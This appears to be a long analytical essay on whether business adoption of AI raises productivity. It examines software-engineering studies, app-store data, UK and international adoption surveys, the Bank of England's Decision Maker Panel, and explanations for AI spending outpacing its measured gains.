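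After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. To measure output, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that engineers completed. Both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance, and the data exclude a rise of more than 12%. The tasks had not become bigger either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

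This is better evidence for the institute's argument than the example it chose, because the data come from companies and cover review directly. The estimated effects are also much smaller. The amount of code rises by 30% instead of several hundred per cent, partly because the estimate covers everyone at a firm that adopted AI, including people who hardly used it. The gain in completed work is between zero and 12%.

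A single company can do much better, at least by its own measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, and it gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

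The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened before the target was set. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with other developers' output in the same months, and they attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, so they cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

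Little changed when the target was announced. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although this may be because productive people use AI more. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The experienced developers in METR's study, who were slower with AI, also worked on large, long-established projects.

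He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not hit the target by splitting their work into smaller ones. The share of pull requests that added features or fixed faults also rose. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI tools reviewed about 19% of pull requests before the target and 84% by the end.

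The company therefore avoided a long queue partly by having people check less. Quality does not seem to have obviously dropped, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. But that measure misses faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. Bhati cites a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In it, organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less reliably, though a survey like that cannot show that AI was the cause.

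The study also tracks spending and output at the same firm over time, which the institute's figures do not. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The company was therefore paying over ten times as much for AI per pull request. This fits the institute's finding that firms invest faster than they gain, but it does not show that the investment was bad. The $856 is a small part of what a software engineer costs each month, and a real 50% increase in a developer's output would be worth far more. Pull request counts cannot show whether the investment was worthwhile, because they do not measure what customers received.

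### Whether anyone wanted the extra software

To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome web browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's store for Android phones, a long decline stopped and partly reversed. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

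The economists then added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total did not rise in any of the stores, so more apps were competing for about the same amount of attention. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the economists cannot tell which. Ratings and downloads are also a poor measure of value, since an app that saves 50 accountants an hour a day would get few of either. Still, the result does not fit well with the idea that firms lose productivity gains because of how they organise their work. If nobody wants an app, a better process, such as faster review, would only release it sooner.

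### How far the example reaches

The GitHub data cover only public projects, and most commercial software is private. In November 2025, only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent were visible from public activity, because the rest used it only on private code. Many public projects are also hobbies or volunteer work, without managers setting deadlines or customers waiting. Based on the company records, the general pattern seems to hold in firms too, but with much smaller gains in code.

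Releases are also a crude measure of output. One may fix a spelling mistake and another may contain a year's work, and many companies update their software continuously without issuing numbered versions. If AI leads developers to put more into each release, a count of releases will understate the gain. The count will also miss code written in one month and released several months later. Chen and Stratton address part of this problem by counting completed tasks and checking their size, and they too find that output rises less than code.

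Bottlenecks can ease, and there is already some evidence of this. Interactive agents raised pull requests by 65%, compared with 11% for autocomplete. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The GitHub study follows developers only into early 2026, so it provides little evidence about the models firms use now. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as expecting AI to clear bottlenecks that do not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

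Whether AI can take over review itself is harder to judge. Bhati points out that if one model writes the code and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains that the code works. But if people must read every line, output is limited by how fast they can read. Bhati suggests matching the checks to the risk, with a light check for a change to a help page and a thorough one for a change to a payment system. By April 2026, the company with the doubling target had begun moving in this direction by letting AI approve some changes without a human reviewer. If that proves safe, the 30% will seem to reflect a difficult transition. Otherwise, firms will have to put people back into review and lose part of the gain in speed.

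Software is unusual because AI has advanced furthest there and its steps leave detailed records, which is why economists study it. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields. The weak-link argument should carry over better, because it depends on how many human steps follow the one that AI speeds up. In the customer-support study, the agent's reply went straight to the customer, so nearly all of the gain reached the final service. A solicitor's draft contract has to get past a partner, the client and the other side's lawyers, and a tool that writes the first draft in a minute doesn't make any of them respond sooner.

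## Surveys of how many firms use AI and how deeply

The software records cover developers and companies that had already taken up AI. The Productivity Institute relies on surveys to show how many organisations use AI and how much they use it. Its announcement gives five survey figures but no source for any of them. Three probably come from McKinsey. The nearest matches for the other two are a study by Accenture and one by a group of economists.

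The Productivity Institute says 89% of organisations use AI somewhere in the business, but a UK government survey published on the day of the announcement found that only 32% of UK businesses use it. Both figures can be right, though the government's is the better guide to an ordinary British firm.

### Where the five figures probably come from

McKinsey surveys people at companies around the world every year about their use of AI. In 2025, 88% of its 1,993 respondents, who came from 105 countries, said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or finance. Nearly two-thirds said their organisation had not begun to scale AI up, and McKinsey classed about 6% as high performers. The institute's 89%, 46% and 6% look like the same measures a year later. *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* (Kelly, 2026) covered McKinsey's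 2026 survey two months before the institute's announcement. McKinsey thought AI was finally paying off for large companies, but with rising costs, and it stressed that organisations gain much less than individuals do, which is also the institute's theme. McKinsey is therefore probably the institute's source, although the announcement does not credit it.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax and also said it had brought "significant" value. If the institute's 6% profit figure uses the same definition, it leaves out firms that got at least 5% of their profits from AI but whose managers thought the value was only moderate. The share of firms getting that much of their profits from AI would then be higher than 6%.

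The group is also small, about 120 of 1,993 people (6%), and each of them had to estimate what profits would have been without AI. A company with £10 million in profit reaches the threshold if £500,000 of it came from AI, and someone who works in marketing may have little idea how much AI contributed.

The closest match for "one in four has changed how work is done" is in Accenture's *Generating Impact* (2026), a UK study from April, in which 23% of employees had seen major processes redesigned for AI. Accenture's online summary does not give the sample size. If this is the source, the institute's "one in four" is a share of employees, not organisations, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 staff redesigns its claims process for AI, and 230 of them work on claims. In a survey of its employees, 23% would say they had seen a process redesigned. A survey of organisations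 would count the insurer as one that had redesigned a process.

Accenture sorts organisations into four stages. "Experimenters" are stuck in pilots, "adopters" have several teams using AI but not at scale, "integrators" use it in production with a narrow impact, and "scalers" have made it central to their operations. The 46% counts every organisation past the first stage, including those that have made little progress since their pilots, so it is compatible with Accenture's finding that only 3% of UK organisations are fully ready for advanced AI agents.

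*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for hours of use. It is based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The institute probably knows this work, because the Economic and Social Research Council helped fund it and also funds the institute, and one of the economists is at King's College London, an institute partner.

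But if this is the source, the institute has applied a finding about executives to "most workers" and treated an average as a statement about the majority. If 60% of executives used AI for 2.5 hours a week and the rest never used it, the average would be 1.5 hours even though most of them used it for more than two. It is more likely that a few heavy users pull up the average, so the statement probably holds for executives. It may not hold for other staff, who may range from programmers with an AI agent running all day to bus drivers with no use for one at work.

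### The government's survey

The government's figures come from *AI adoption survey 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). Between 7 January and 21 April 2026, interviewers completed 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses with five or more staff. The department's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) includes case studies of a mid-sized hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer and a charity for outdoor play, which give an idea of the firms a survey like this can reach.

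*Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using at least one AI technology doubled from 16% to 32% in a year. With this many interviews, the margin of error on the 32% figure is roughly 1.5 percentage points either way, or a little more after weighting, so the rise is too large to be due to chance. Use was highest in information and communication, at 61%, followed by real estate at 45%. The share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%.

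Half of the adopters reported an overall rise in productivity, which they described as modest. On costs, 24% reported a reduction and 9% an increase, while 64% had seen no immediate effect. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. The department describes the impacts as "self-reported", and such reports can be wrong. The developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and a firm's manager is even further from the work than a developer is.

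Among adopters, 67% cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of what to use AI for as a barrier, which fits the institute's view that firms are not getting the most out of a capable technology. But 65% of firms without AI cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. Some of them may be wrong about that, but others, such as a coach company, may have considered what AI would do for them and reasonably decided to wait.

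The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found a similar share using a different survey. *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (ONS, 2026) uses the ONS's regular survey of business conditions, and its AI figures cover firms with ten or more employees. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports that the share using AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. The true figure for UK firms of this kind is probably far below 89%, since two official surveys with different questions and samples found 32% and 35%.

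### How 89% and 32% can both be right

Firm size explains much of the 57-percentage-point gap between the two figures. Small firms far outnumber large ones, so they largely determine the result of any survey that represents all businesses. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, by contrast, 38% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

The government found that 52% of larger firms used AI, 20 percentage points more than businesses as a whole. The consultancy BCG cites ONS data in which 60% of firms with 10 to 49 employees were not using AI, compared with 33% of those with more than 250. So at most 67% of the largest firms were using it, well below 89%.

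What counts as use matters more in a large organisation, because it has more places where somebody might be using AI. Suppose that any team has a 20% chance of using it, whichever firm the team belongs to. A firm with only one team has a 20% chance of counting as a user. For a firm with ten teams, the chance that at least one uses AI is:

chance of use somewhere = 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 1 − 0.107 = 89%

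Teams in the same firm tend to copy each other, and some firms ban AI, so the real effect is smaller. But the example shows how 89% of large organisations could be using AI "somewhere in the business" while four teams in five were not using it.

Weighting can produce a difference of the same size from a single set of firms. Take 90 small firms with 10 employees each and 10 large ones with 500 each, and suppose 30% of the small firms and 90% of the large ones use AI. That makes 27 small firms and 9 large ones:

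- Share of firms that use AI: (27 + 9) ÷ 100 = 36%
- Share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI: (270 + 4,500) ÷ 5,900 = 81%

The 36% figure is more useful for judging how many businesses still need help, while the 81% figure is more useful for estimating the effect on national output, since large firms produce so much of it. However, the 81% includes every employee of a firm that uses AI, even those who never use it themselves. McKinsey instead weights its answers by each country's share of world output.

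Country probably matters less than firm size. Official counts are also low for ordinary firms in the United States, home of the largest AI companies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 14% of retail businesses use AI, which is below the national average. Yotzov and colleagues found a far higher rate than the official figures, 69% of firms across four countries, including the UK and the United States. They asked senior executives, and found more use at younger and more productive firms.

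Who chooses to answer can matter as much as who is asked. A manager who has just bought an AI system has more to say in a survey about AI than one who has not thought about it. Suppose 52% of firms use AI, the government's figure for larger firms, and users are four times as likely as non-users to take part:

share of users among those who answer = (0.52 × 4) ÷ (0.52 × 4 + 0.48 × 1) = 81%

Nobody knows the true ratio for McKinsey's survey, but British surveys of small firms suggest that the choice of sample can have an effect this large. The British Chambers of Commerce, a business network, found that 54% of firms were using AI in early 2026, up from 35% in 2025, according to Workplace Insight's *Half of SMEs using AI with limited impact on headcount (so far)*. According to the British Chambers of Commerce's *Major jump in tech adoption*, 668 firms answered online. Nearly all had fewer than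 250 staff, and 31% were manufacturers, a much larger share than in the economy. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, from Enterprise Nation, which supports small firms, draws on an online survey of 1,320 of them. The highest figure is in Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026), which covers a survey by Intuit, the maker of the accounting software QuickBooks.

| Survey | Firms asked | When | Share using AI |
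|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation | 1,320 micro and small UK firms | May 2026 | 21%, regularly |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | 3,503 UK firms with five or more staff | January to April 2026 | 32%, at least one AI technology |
| ONS | UK firms with ten or more staff | June 2026 | 35%, at least one AI technology |
| British Chambers of Commerce | 668 UK firms, 94% of them small or medium-sized | January to February 2026 | 54%, actively |
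| Intuit | British small businesses | Published November 2026 | 88%, regularly |

Enterprise Nation and Intuit both report "regular" AI use by small British firms, but their results are 67 points apart. The difference in dates cannot explain this gap, because Intuit's figure was already 68% in October 2025, seven months before Enterprise Nation found 21%. Chance cannot explain it either, since it would move the result from even the smallest of these samples by only about four points. Most of the difference must come from which firms each survey reached and how it worded the question. People can therefore cite recent surveys to support opposite claims about whether British small businesses have embraced AI or ignored it.

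The official surveys also have weaknesses, one of which probably makes their figures too low. In the first government survey in 2025, which the science and technology department commissioned and describes in *AI Adoption Research* (DSIT), interviewers asked to speak to the person who oversees technology in each business. That person knows which systems the firm has paid for but may not know that someone in accounts pastes difficult emails into a free chatbot, or that software the firm has had for years now includes an AI feature. A firm where half the staff use AI on their own initiative could therefore count as a non-user.

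### Why reported gains can fall as more firms adopt AI

The share of adopters reporting higher employee productivity fell between the government's two surveys. This would support the institute if it meant that AI had disappointed the firms using it, but the number of adopters had doubled, so about half of the users in the second survey were new to AI and may have differed from the earlier ones.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 16 use AI in the first year, and 12 of those (75%) report higher productivity. In the second year, the same 12 do so again. Another 16 firms have started using AI, mostly to draft the occasional letter, and only 4 of them report higher productivity. The share of AI users reporting higher productivity has fallen by a third, to 50% (16 of 32), although none of the original users is doing worse.

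The same thing happens to the average size of the gain. Suppose the firms are equally large, the original users gain 4% each and the new ones 1%:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI, out of 100 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gain among users | 4% | 2.5% |
| Average gain across all 100 firms | 0.64% | 0.8% |

The average user's gain falls by more than a third, while the gain for the whole group of firms rises by a quarter. The group's total gain, in the last row, is what matters for UK productivity. Estimating it from a survey that asks only adopters about their gains requires multiplying the average gain by the number of adopters.

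Only the 16 and the 32 in this example are real figures. The original users may also have become less enthusiastic, perhaps because they had already made the easy savings, and both explanations could be true. Comparing firms by how long they have used AI would show whether this happened. If firms that started before 2025 still report the same gains as they did then, the newcomers explain the fall, but if their gains have shrunk, the institute has a stronger case.

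Many of the firms using AI are new to it, which may partly explain why the institute finds that AI use is "still shallow". A firm that started six months ago is likely to use AI lightly even if it is well managed. Some of the gap between what AI could do and what it delivers may therefore close by itself as these firms gain experience. The institute attributes the gap to management, but a survey taken at one point in time, when half the users are beginners, cannot separate poor management from a late start.

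### Measuring depth

The ONS uses the number of AI technologies per business as a rough indicator of how deeply firms use AI, which a yes-or-no question about adoption cannot show. The Next Web reports that the average adopter now uses 1.6 technologies, up from 1.4, and describes this in its headline as "barely scratching the surface".

That is a harsh reading, because newcomers hold this average down too. Suppose the 12% of firms that used AI in 2023 had 1.4 technologies each, and the 23% that have joined since then also have 1.4 each. For the average across all 35% to be 1.6, the original group must now have about 2:

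(12 × 2.0 + 23 × 1.4) ÷ 35 = 1.6

On these assumptions, the early users have expanded their range of tools by more than 40%, but the overall average has risen by only 14%.

The number of technologies a firm uses is a weak measure of how deeply it uses AI. A shop whose owner once tried a chatbot, an image generator and a translation tool counts as using more technologies than a law firm where all the solicitors work with one AI system every day. The type of technology is a little more informative. BCG, using the government's first survey, reports that 85% of firms with AI used it to process or generate text and only 7% used agents. Those interviews took place in early 2025, when agents were new, so the 7% figure is probably out of date.

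Where firms use AI also indicates how deeply they use it. In the 2026 government survey, 81% of firms that used AI or planned to named administration, 71% marketing and 66% IT. Administration is a natural place to start, but it is seldom what a firm sells. A hotel that uses AI to write its rotas faster, for example, still has the same number of rooms to let. These answers are better evidence of shallow use than the count of technologies. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* similarly reports that just 6% of small firms in Enterprise Nation's survey had embedded AI in daily work across the business.

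The government also asked adopters what percentage of their staff use AI, how often they use it and how much the firm spends on it. Multiplied together, the first two would come close to the measure of depth that matters most for productivity:

AI hours as a share of all hours = share of staff who use AI × their average hours of use ÷ their average working week

If a quarter of the staff use AI for 1.5 hours of a 37.5-hour week, AI is involved in 1% of the firm's working time. At a firm where everyone uses it for 10 hours a week, the share is 27%. Both firms are part of the 32%, and both would be part of the 89%. Even with perfect answers, the formula would not count work that an autonomous agent does without taking up any of an employee's time. Managers can also only guess at the hours their staff spend with a chatbot, so records from the software itself would be more accurate for the tools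 an employer pays for.

Software records do not show whether firms have reorganised, so surveys are more useful for that. In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking American businesses about their use of AI in 15 functions, from finance to research and development, and about changes they had made because of it, including staff training and adjustments to workflows. It revised its main question on AI use at the same time, so figures from before and after are not directly comparable. Because the same businesses answer both sets of questions, economists can check whether those that changed their workflows also use AI in more parts of the business. They cannot check this with the institute's "89%" and "one in four", which may not come from the same survey.

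## Surveys of what firms spend on AI and what they get back

Testing The Productivity Institute's finding requires figures for both spending and gains. The evidence on gains in the UK is fairly good. The best survey, run by the Bank of England, puts them at about 0.5% of productivity over three years. Investment is probably outpacing these gains, but nobody has shown this properly because there is much less evidence on spending.

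### What UK firms spend

The Productivity Institute gives no spending figure in its announcement, but its sponsor, Bytes, cites a Red Hat survey in which IT managers planned an average increase of 32% for 2026. Plans often change, and an average of percentages can mislead. If one firm goes from £1,000 to £3,000 and another from £1 million to £1.1 million, the average increase is 105%, but their combined spending rises by only 10%.

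Official investment statistics can't show how much firms spend on AI, because they have no separate line for it and count a monthly chatbot subscription as a running cost. The government's adoption survey does ask firms what they spend on AI. If it repeats the question every year, the answers will be a much better guide than Red Hat's survey.

The most useful UK figure for now concerns the supply of AI. In *Half a per cent in three years*, Heaton (2026), a technology adviser in Sheffield, summarises the AI findings in the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The Bank estimates that slightly less than a fifth of the UK's growth so far in 2026 came from new AI activity. It thinks this growth comes mainly from developing and installing AI, not from wider gains among the businesses that use it.

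A rough calculation supports the institute's claim more directly than any figure in its announcement. UK output in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.0% higher than a year before. If a fifth of that increase came from AI activity, the activity added about 0.4% to national output in a year. The gains that firms report from using AI come to less than 0.2% a year. On these numbers, the annual value of AI activity is rising by more than twice as much as the annual gain to users.

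However, AI activity in the UK differs from spending by UK firms. British AI companies also sell abroad, and investors pay for data centres long before customers do, both of which inflate the 0.4% as a measure of what UK firms spend. The figure also leaves out some of that spending, because a British firm's subscription to an American chatbot adds to imports and not to UK output.

Even if firms' spending on AI were shown to be growing faster than their gains from it, they would not necessarily be losing money. For example, a firm might double its AI spending from £10,000 to £20,000 a year while its annual gain from AI rises by two-thirds, from £15,000 to £25,000. It would be £5,000 better off in both years.

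### The Decision Maker Panel

The Bank's estimate of the gains comes from its Decision Maker Panel, a monthly online survey of UK businesses with ten or more employees. The Bank started the panel in 2016 to follow sales, prices, jobs, wages and investment. According to Yotzov and colleagues, about 2,500 firms respond each month, and over 90% of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2025) gives 2,142 responses for November 2025, one of the months when the panel asked about AI.

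A team at the University of Nottingham recruits the executives by telephone, confirms who they are and where they work, and does not pay them to take part. This helps keep out impostors, who can make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups such as senior executives, according to one estimate that Yotzov and colleagues cite. The panel also avoids much of the bias that comes from asking people to take part in a survey about AI. Its members joined a general survey about their business, so managers with no interest in AI are as likely to be included as enthusiasts.

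The question is worded more strictly than in most surveys. Slides by Bunn, a Bank economist who worked on the research, show that it asks how adopting AI has affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. An executive who thinks staff are writing emails faster, but has seen no change in sales volume or headcount, should answer that there has been no effect.

In the November 2026 report, firms on the panel estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over three years. As Heaton puts it, a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago now handles about one more because of AI.

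Whether that is a poor return depends on what the AI cost. Suppose a firm has 200 staff who cost £40,000 each, and AI lets it do the same work with 0.5% less labour, which saves one job, or £40,000 a year. If an AI subscription costs £240 a year and the firm buys one for everybody, it pays £48,000 and loses £8,000. If the whole saving comes from 60 people and the firm buys subscriptions only for them, it pays £14,400 and gains £25,600. The prices are invented, but the example shows that a gain too small to notice in the accounts can still be worth paying for, and that buying subscriptions for people who have little use for them can turn it into a loss.

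The firm gets the £40,000 only if it employs one fewer person or finds customers for the extra work. So far, firms on the panel report almost no effect of AI on employment. The Bank's Agents, who visit businesses around the country, hear that AI is making firms less likely to hire or to replace people who leave, so some of the saving may come gradually.

The 0.5% figure is still the executives' opinion. Yotzov and colleagues checked the panel's answers on sales and employment against company accounts and found that they matched very closely, which shows that the executives know their firms' figures. But company accounts don't record what AI contributed. To estimate that, an executive has to imagine the same three years without AI, when wages, taxes and demand were also changing. The programmers in METR's trial got a much easier comparison wrong.

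The estimate could also be too low, because executives who think the effect is slight will probably answer "none". If nine firms in ten had gained 0.3% but reported no gain, the true average would be nearly 0.8% instead of 0.5%, which is much higher but still small.

### Executives in four countries

The panel also supplied the UK part of the study by Yotzov and colleagues, whose team includes the economists Nicholas Bloom and Jose Maria Barrero. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they put the same questions to all of their nearly 6,000 executives. They found that 89% had seen no effect of AI on sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% had seen none on employment. (The first version of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues gave the share who had seen no effect as "over 80%", and some news reports still use that figure.)

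In the UK government's survey, about 16% of all businesses used AI and reported higher productivity, which is not far from the 11% of executives who reported any effect in the four-country study. The two results seem to conflict because half of the firms using AI in the UK survey reported a gain, but only 32% of businesses in that survey used AI.

Because most firms report no gain, the average is a poor guide to how much the others gain. If one firm in ten had gained and the rest had seen no change, an average gain of 0.5% would mean the successful firms had gained 5% on average. Similarly, the Bank's Agents increasingly hear that firms using AI "proficiently and at sufficient scale" can automate routine administration and speed up knowledge work.

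The executives expected much more from the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. The Americans were the most optimistic about productivity, at 2.25%. Since productivity here is output per employee, its growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of employment:

0.8% − (−0.7%) = 1.5%, or 1.4% before rounding the parts

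About half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people rather than producing more. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that this would cut about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

UK firms have since become more hopeful. MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates* reports that, early in 2026, firms surveyed by the Bank expected AI to add 0.6% a year to their productivity over three years. Jonathan Haskel, an economist and former UK interest-rate setter, told MNI that this was "really a lot". By November, according to Heaton, the firms expected about 0.9 percentage points a year. Over three years that is roughly 2.7%, more than five times what they think AI has added so far. The annual figure is also higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 points a year that the institute thinks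 the UK could gain by closing the ambition gap.

Firms' expectations are therefore clearly ahead of their results, and the data on both come from the same panel. This is the best-supported version of the institute's finding, though it concerns firms' expectations rather than their spending.

### Surveys by companies and trade bodies

Commercial surveys of the payoff from AI give figures from 3% to 80%, largely because they ask about gains of very different sizes. Most of the sponsors sell AI or help firms use it.

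Digitalisation World's *UK businesses continue using traditional productivity metrics despite AI adoption* covers research by Smartsheet, which sells work management software. National Technology News' *UK businesses failing to see AI gains finds CMI study* covers a survey by the Chartered Management Institute, a professional body that trains managers. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reports a figure from Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies buying technology. YouGov surveyed UK organisations for Snowflake, which sells data and AI software.

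| Sponsor | Share | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Smartsheet | 80% of UK leaders | AI is helping to improve productivity |
| Chartered Management Institute | 70% of managers | AI is improving productivity at their organisation |
| Snowflake | 23% of UK organisations | Gains from AI at scale |
| Chartered Management Institute | 5% of managers | "Transformational" gains |
| Gartner | 3% of organisations | They have hit their goals for productivity and savings |

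In the managers' survey, 70% thought AI was raising productivity and 26% reported no gain. These results could have supported the opposite of the National Technology News headline, which says businesses are "failing to see AI gains".

Gartner's 3% depends as much on the goals organisations set as on the technology. A company that aimed to cut costs by 30% and managed 10% missed its goal, even though it cut them by more than a company that met a goal of 2% by managing 3%. The 3% is good evidence that organisations expected too much, or at least more than they have had so far, but weak evidence that they gained nothing.

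*UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth*, by the business lobby group CBI, cites research by the Oliver Wyman Forum and the New York Stock Exchange. In it, 49% of the organisations furthest ahead in deploying AI said it had met or beaten their expectations for return on investment, compared with 15% of those furthest behind. The CBI treats this gap as a reason to help more firms expand their use of AI. But firms tend to expand projects that are going well and stop those that are not, so the gap would appear even if expanding did nothing to improve returns.

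PwC's *Act now* reports that, among more than 1,200 business leaders in 19 countries, the top 20% of organisations get nearly three-quarters of all the returns from AI. On average, an organisation in the top fifth gets about 12 times as much as one outside it. If PwC is counting returns in money, some of this gap is due to size, since a bank with 50,000 staff will get more out of almost any tool than a bank with 500. PwC is a consultancy that offers to help British firms join the leaders, and a figure showing that most firms get little and a few get a lot is useful for selling that help, as it was for Bytes.

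Many of the people answering these surveys have no records to base their answers on. Version 1, an IT services company, found that only 16% of leaders consistently track the outcomes of their AI projects. A firm that didn't record how long a job took before AI cannot calculate how much time it has saved, so the manager filling in the survey has to guess. Heaton, whose company also sells advice on AI, tells firms to time the work for two weeks before they buy anything. Smartsheet criticizes firms that still rely on "hours worked and tasks completed". Those records are useful, though, because tasks completed per hour is a measure of productivity, provided the tasks stay the same size.

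Heaton cites a survey in which UK workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week fixing AI output, but the institute says most workers use AI for no more than one to two hours a week. The two figures cannot both describe a typical UK worker, though the workers in the survey Heaton cites may have been unusually heavy users.

The British Chambers of Commerce reported in December 2026 that firms were saving time with AI. Trials on single tasks suggest this is probably right, but only the Bank's question tests whether the saved time led to more sales per employee. The panel deserves more weight than all the commercial surveys combined, because the people who run it have no AI product to sell, it includes firms that don't care about AI, and its question is about something executives already count.

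### Why spending might run ahead of gains

If firms do spend on AI faster than they gain from it, they may be wasting the money, they may be waiting for the investment to pay off, or the benefit may be going to somebody else. A firm that is wasting money should stop, but one in the middle of a slow investment would lose what it has already put in if it stopped.

There is some evidence of waste. In TechRadar's *The cost of being half-hearted in AI*, Ciaran Cosgrave recalls that Andrew Macdonald, the president of Uber, described the company's AI spending as becoming "harder to justify". The low hours of use also suggest that many employers pay for licences that staff seldom use. Still, most firms on the Bank's panel expect bigger gains than they have had, which suggests they don't think they are wasting their money. They could be wrong, since a manager who has signed a three-year contract has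 a reason to expect it to work.

A delay would be normal for a major technology. In *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率*, written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Bloom as saying that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. Bloom says such technologies usually need more than ten years, in line with the "productivity J-curve", in which the costs of reorganising come before the benefits. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so on that timetable surveys from 2026 would show little effect even if the technology were very successful. Many of the UK firms using AI had also started within the past year, so a survey question about the past three years covers time before they had it.

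A firm can use delay to excuse any result, since it can always say that the gains from a failed AI project will come next year. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports a similar concern from Bailey, who warned that investors may be counting on gains that arrive late or never. The executives' forecasts are easier to check because they cover a fixed period, the three years from the winter of 2025–26. By early 2029, the same panels could show whether productivity rose by anything like 1.4%.

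The benefit may also be going to customers, staff or AI companies, which could explain why so few firms get much of their profit from AI. It explains the Bank's result much less well, because the panel survey does not cover profit. If a firm used AI to serve more customers with the same staff and passed the whole benefit on in lower prices, its volume of sales per employee would still go up, but most executives say theirs has not.

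The question is about volumes, and that argument works only if executives answer in volumes rather than pounds. In the earlier accountancy example, staff prepared a third more accounts per hour, but because the price also fell, the firm's income per hour rose only 7%, from £50 to £53.33. A finance director who looked at income would miss most of the gain. Some executives on the panel probably do this, though it would be surprising if it explained the answers of nine firms in ten.

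Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, find that firms producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. Prices of data-centre components such as memory chips have also climbed, while AI's effect on productivity across the economy still appears small. The Bank describes much the same pattern in the UK. This growth does not prove that AI companies are taking the gains from AI, because their sales are their customers' spending and would be just as high if the customers wasted every pound. To show that suppliers were taking the gains, an economist would first have to find that their customers had become more productive, and then that the suppliers had raised their prices in response.

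Delay is the most plausible of these explanations for firms that have begun retraining staff and changing how they work, because the benefits of that spending should come later. It is much less plausible for firms that have only bought licences. The institute says only one in four firms has changed how work is done, so waste could easily be common among the rest, even if each wastes only a little.

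### Data that could tell them apart

An economist could tell these explanations apart by following the same firms for several years and recording other measures besides profit. The table shows what each explanation predicts for firms that use AI, compared with similar firms that do not.

| Explanation | Output per hour | Profit | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | No change | Lower, by the cost of the AI | Firms cancel licences when contracts end |
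| Delay | Flat or lower at first, then higher | Flat or lower at first, then higher | Firms that started earlier pull ahead |
| Gains go to customers | Higher | Little change | Prices fall |
| Gains go to workers | Higher | Little change | Pay rises for the same hours |
| Gains go to AI suppliers | Higher | Little change | Firms pay more for the same amount of AI |

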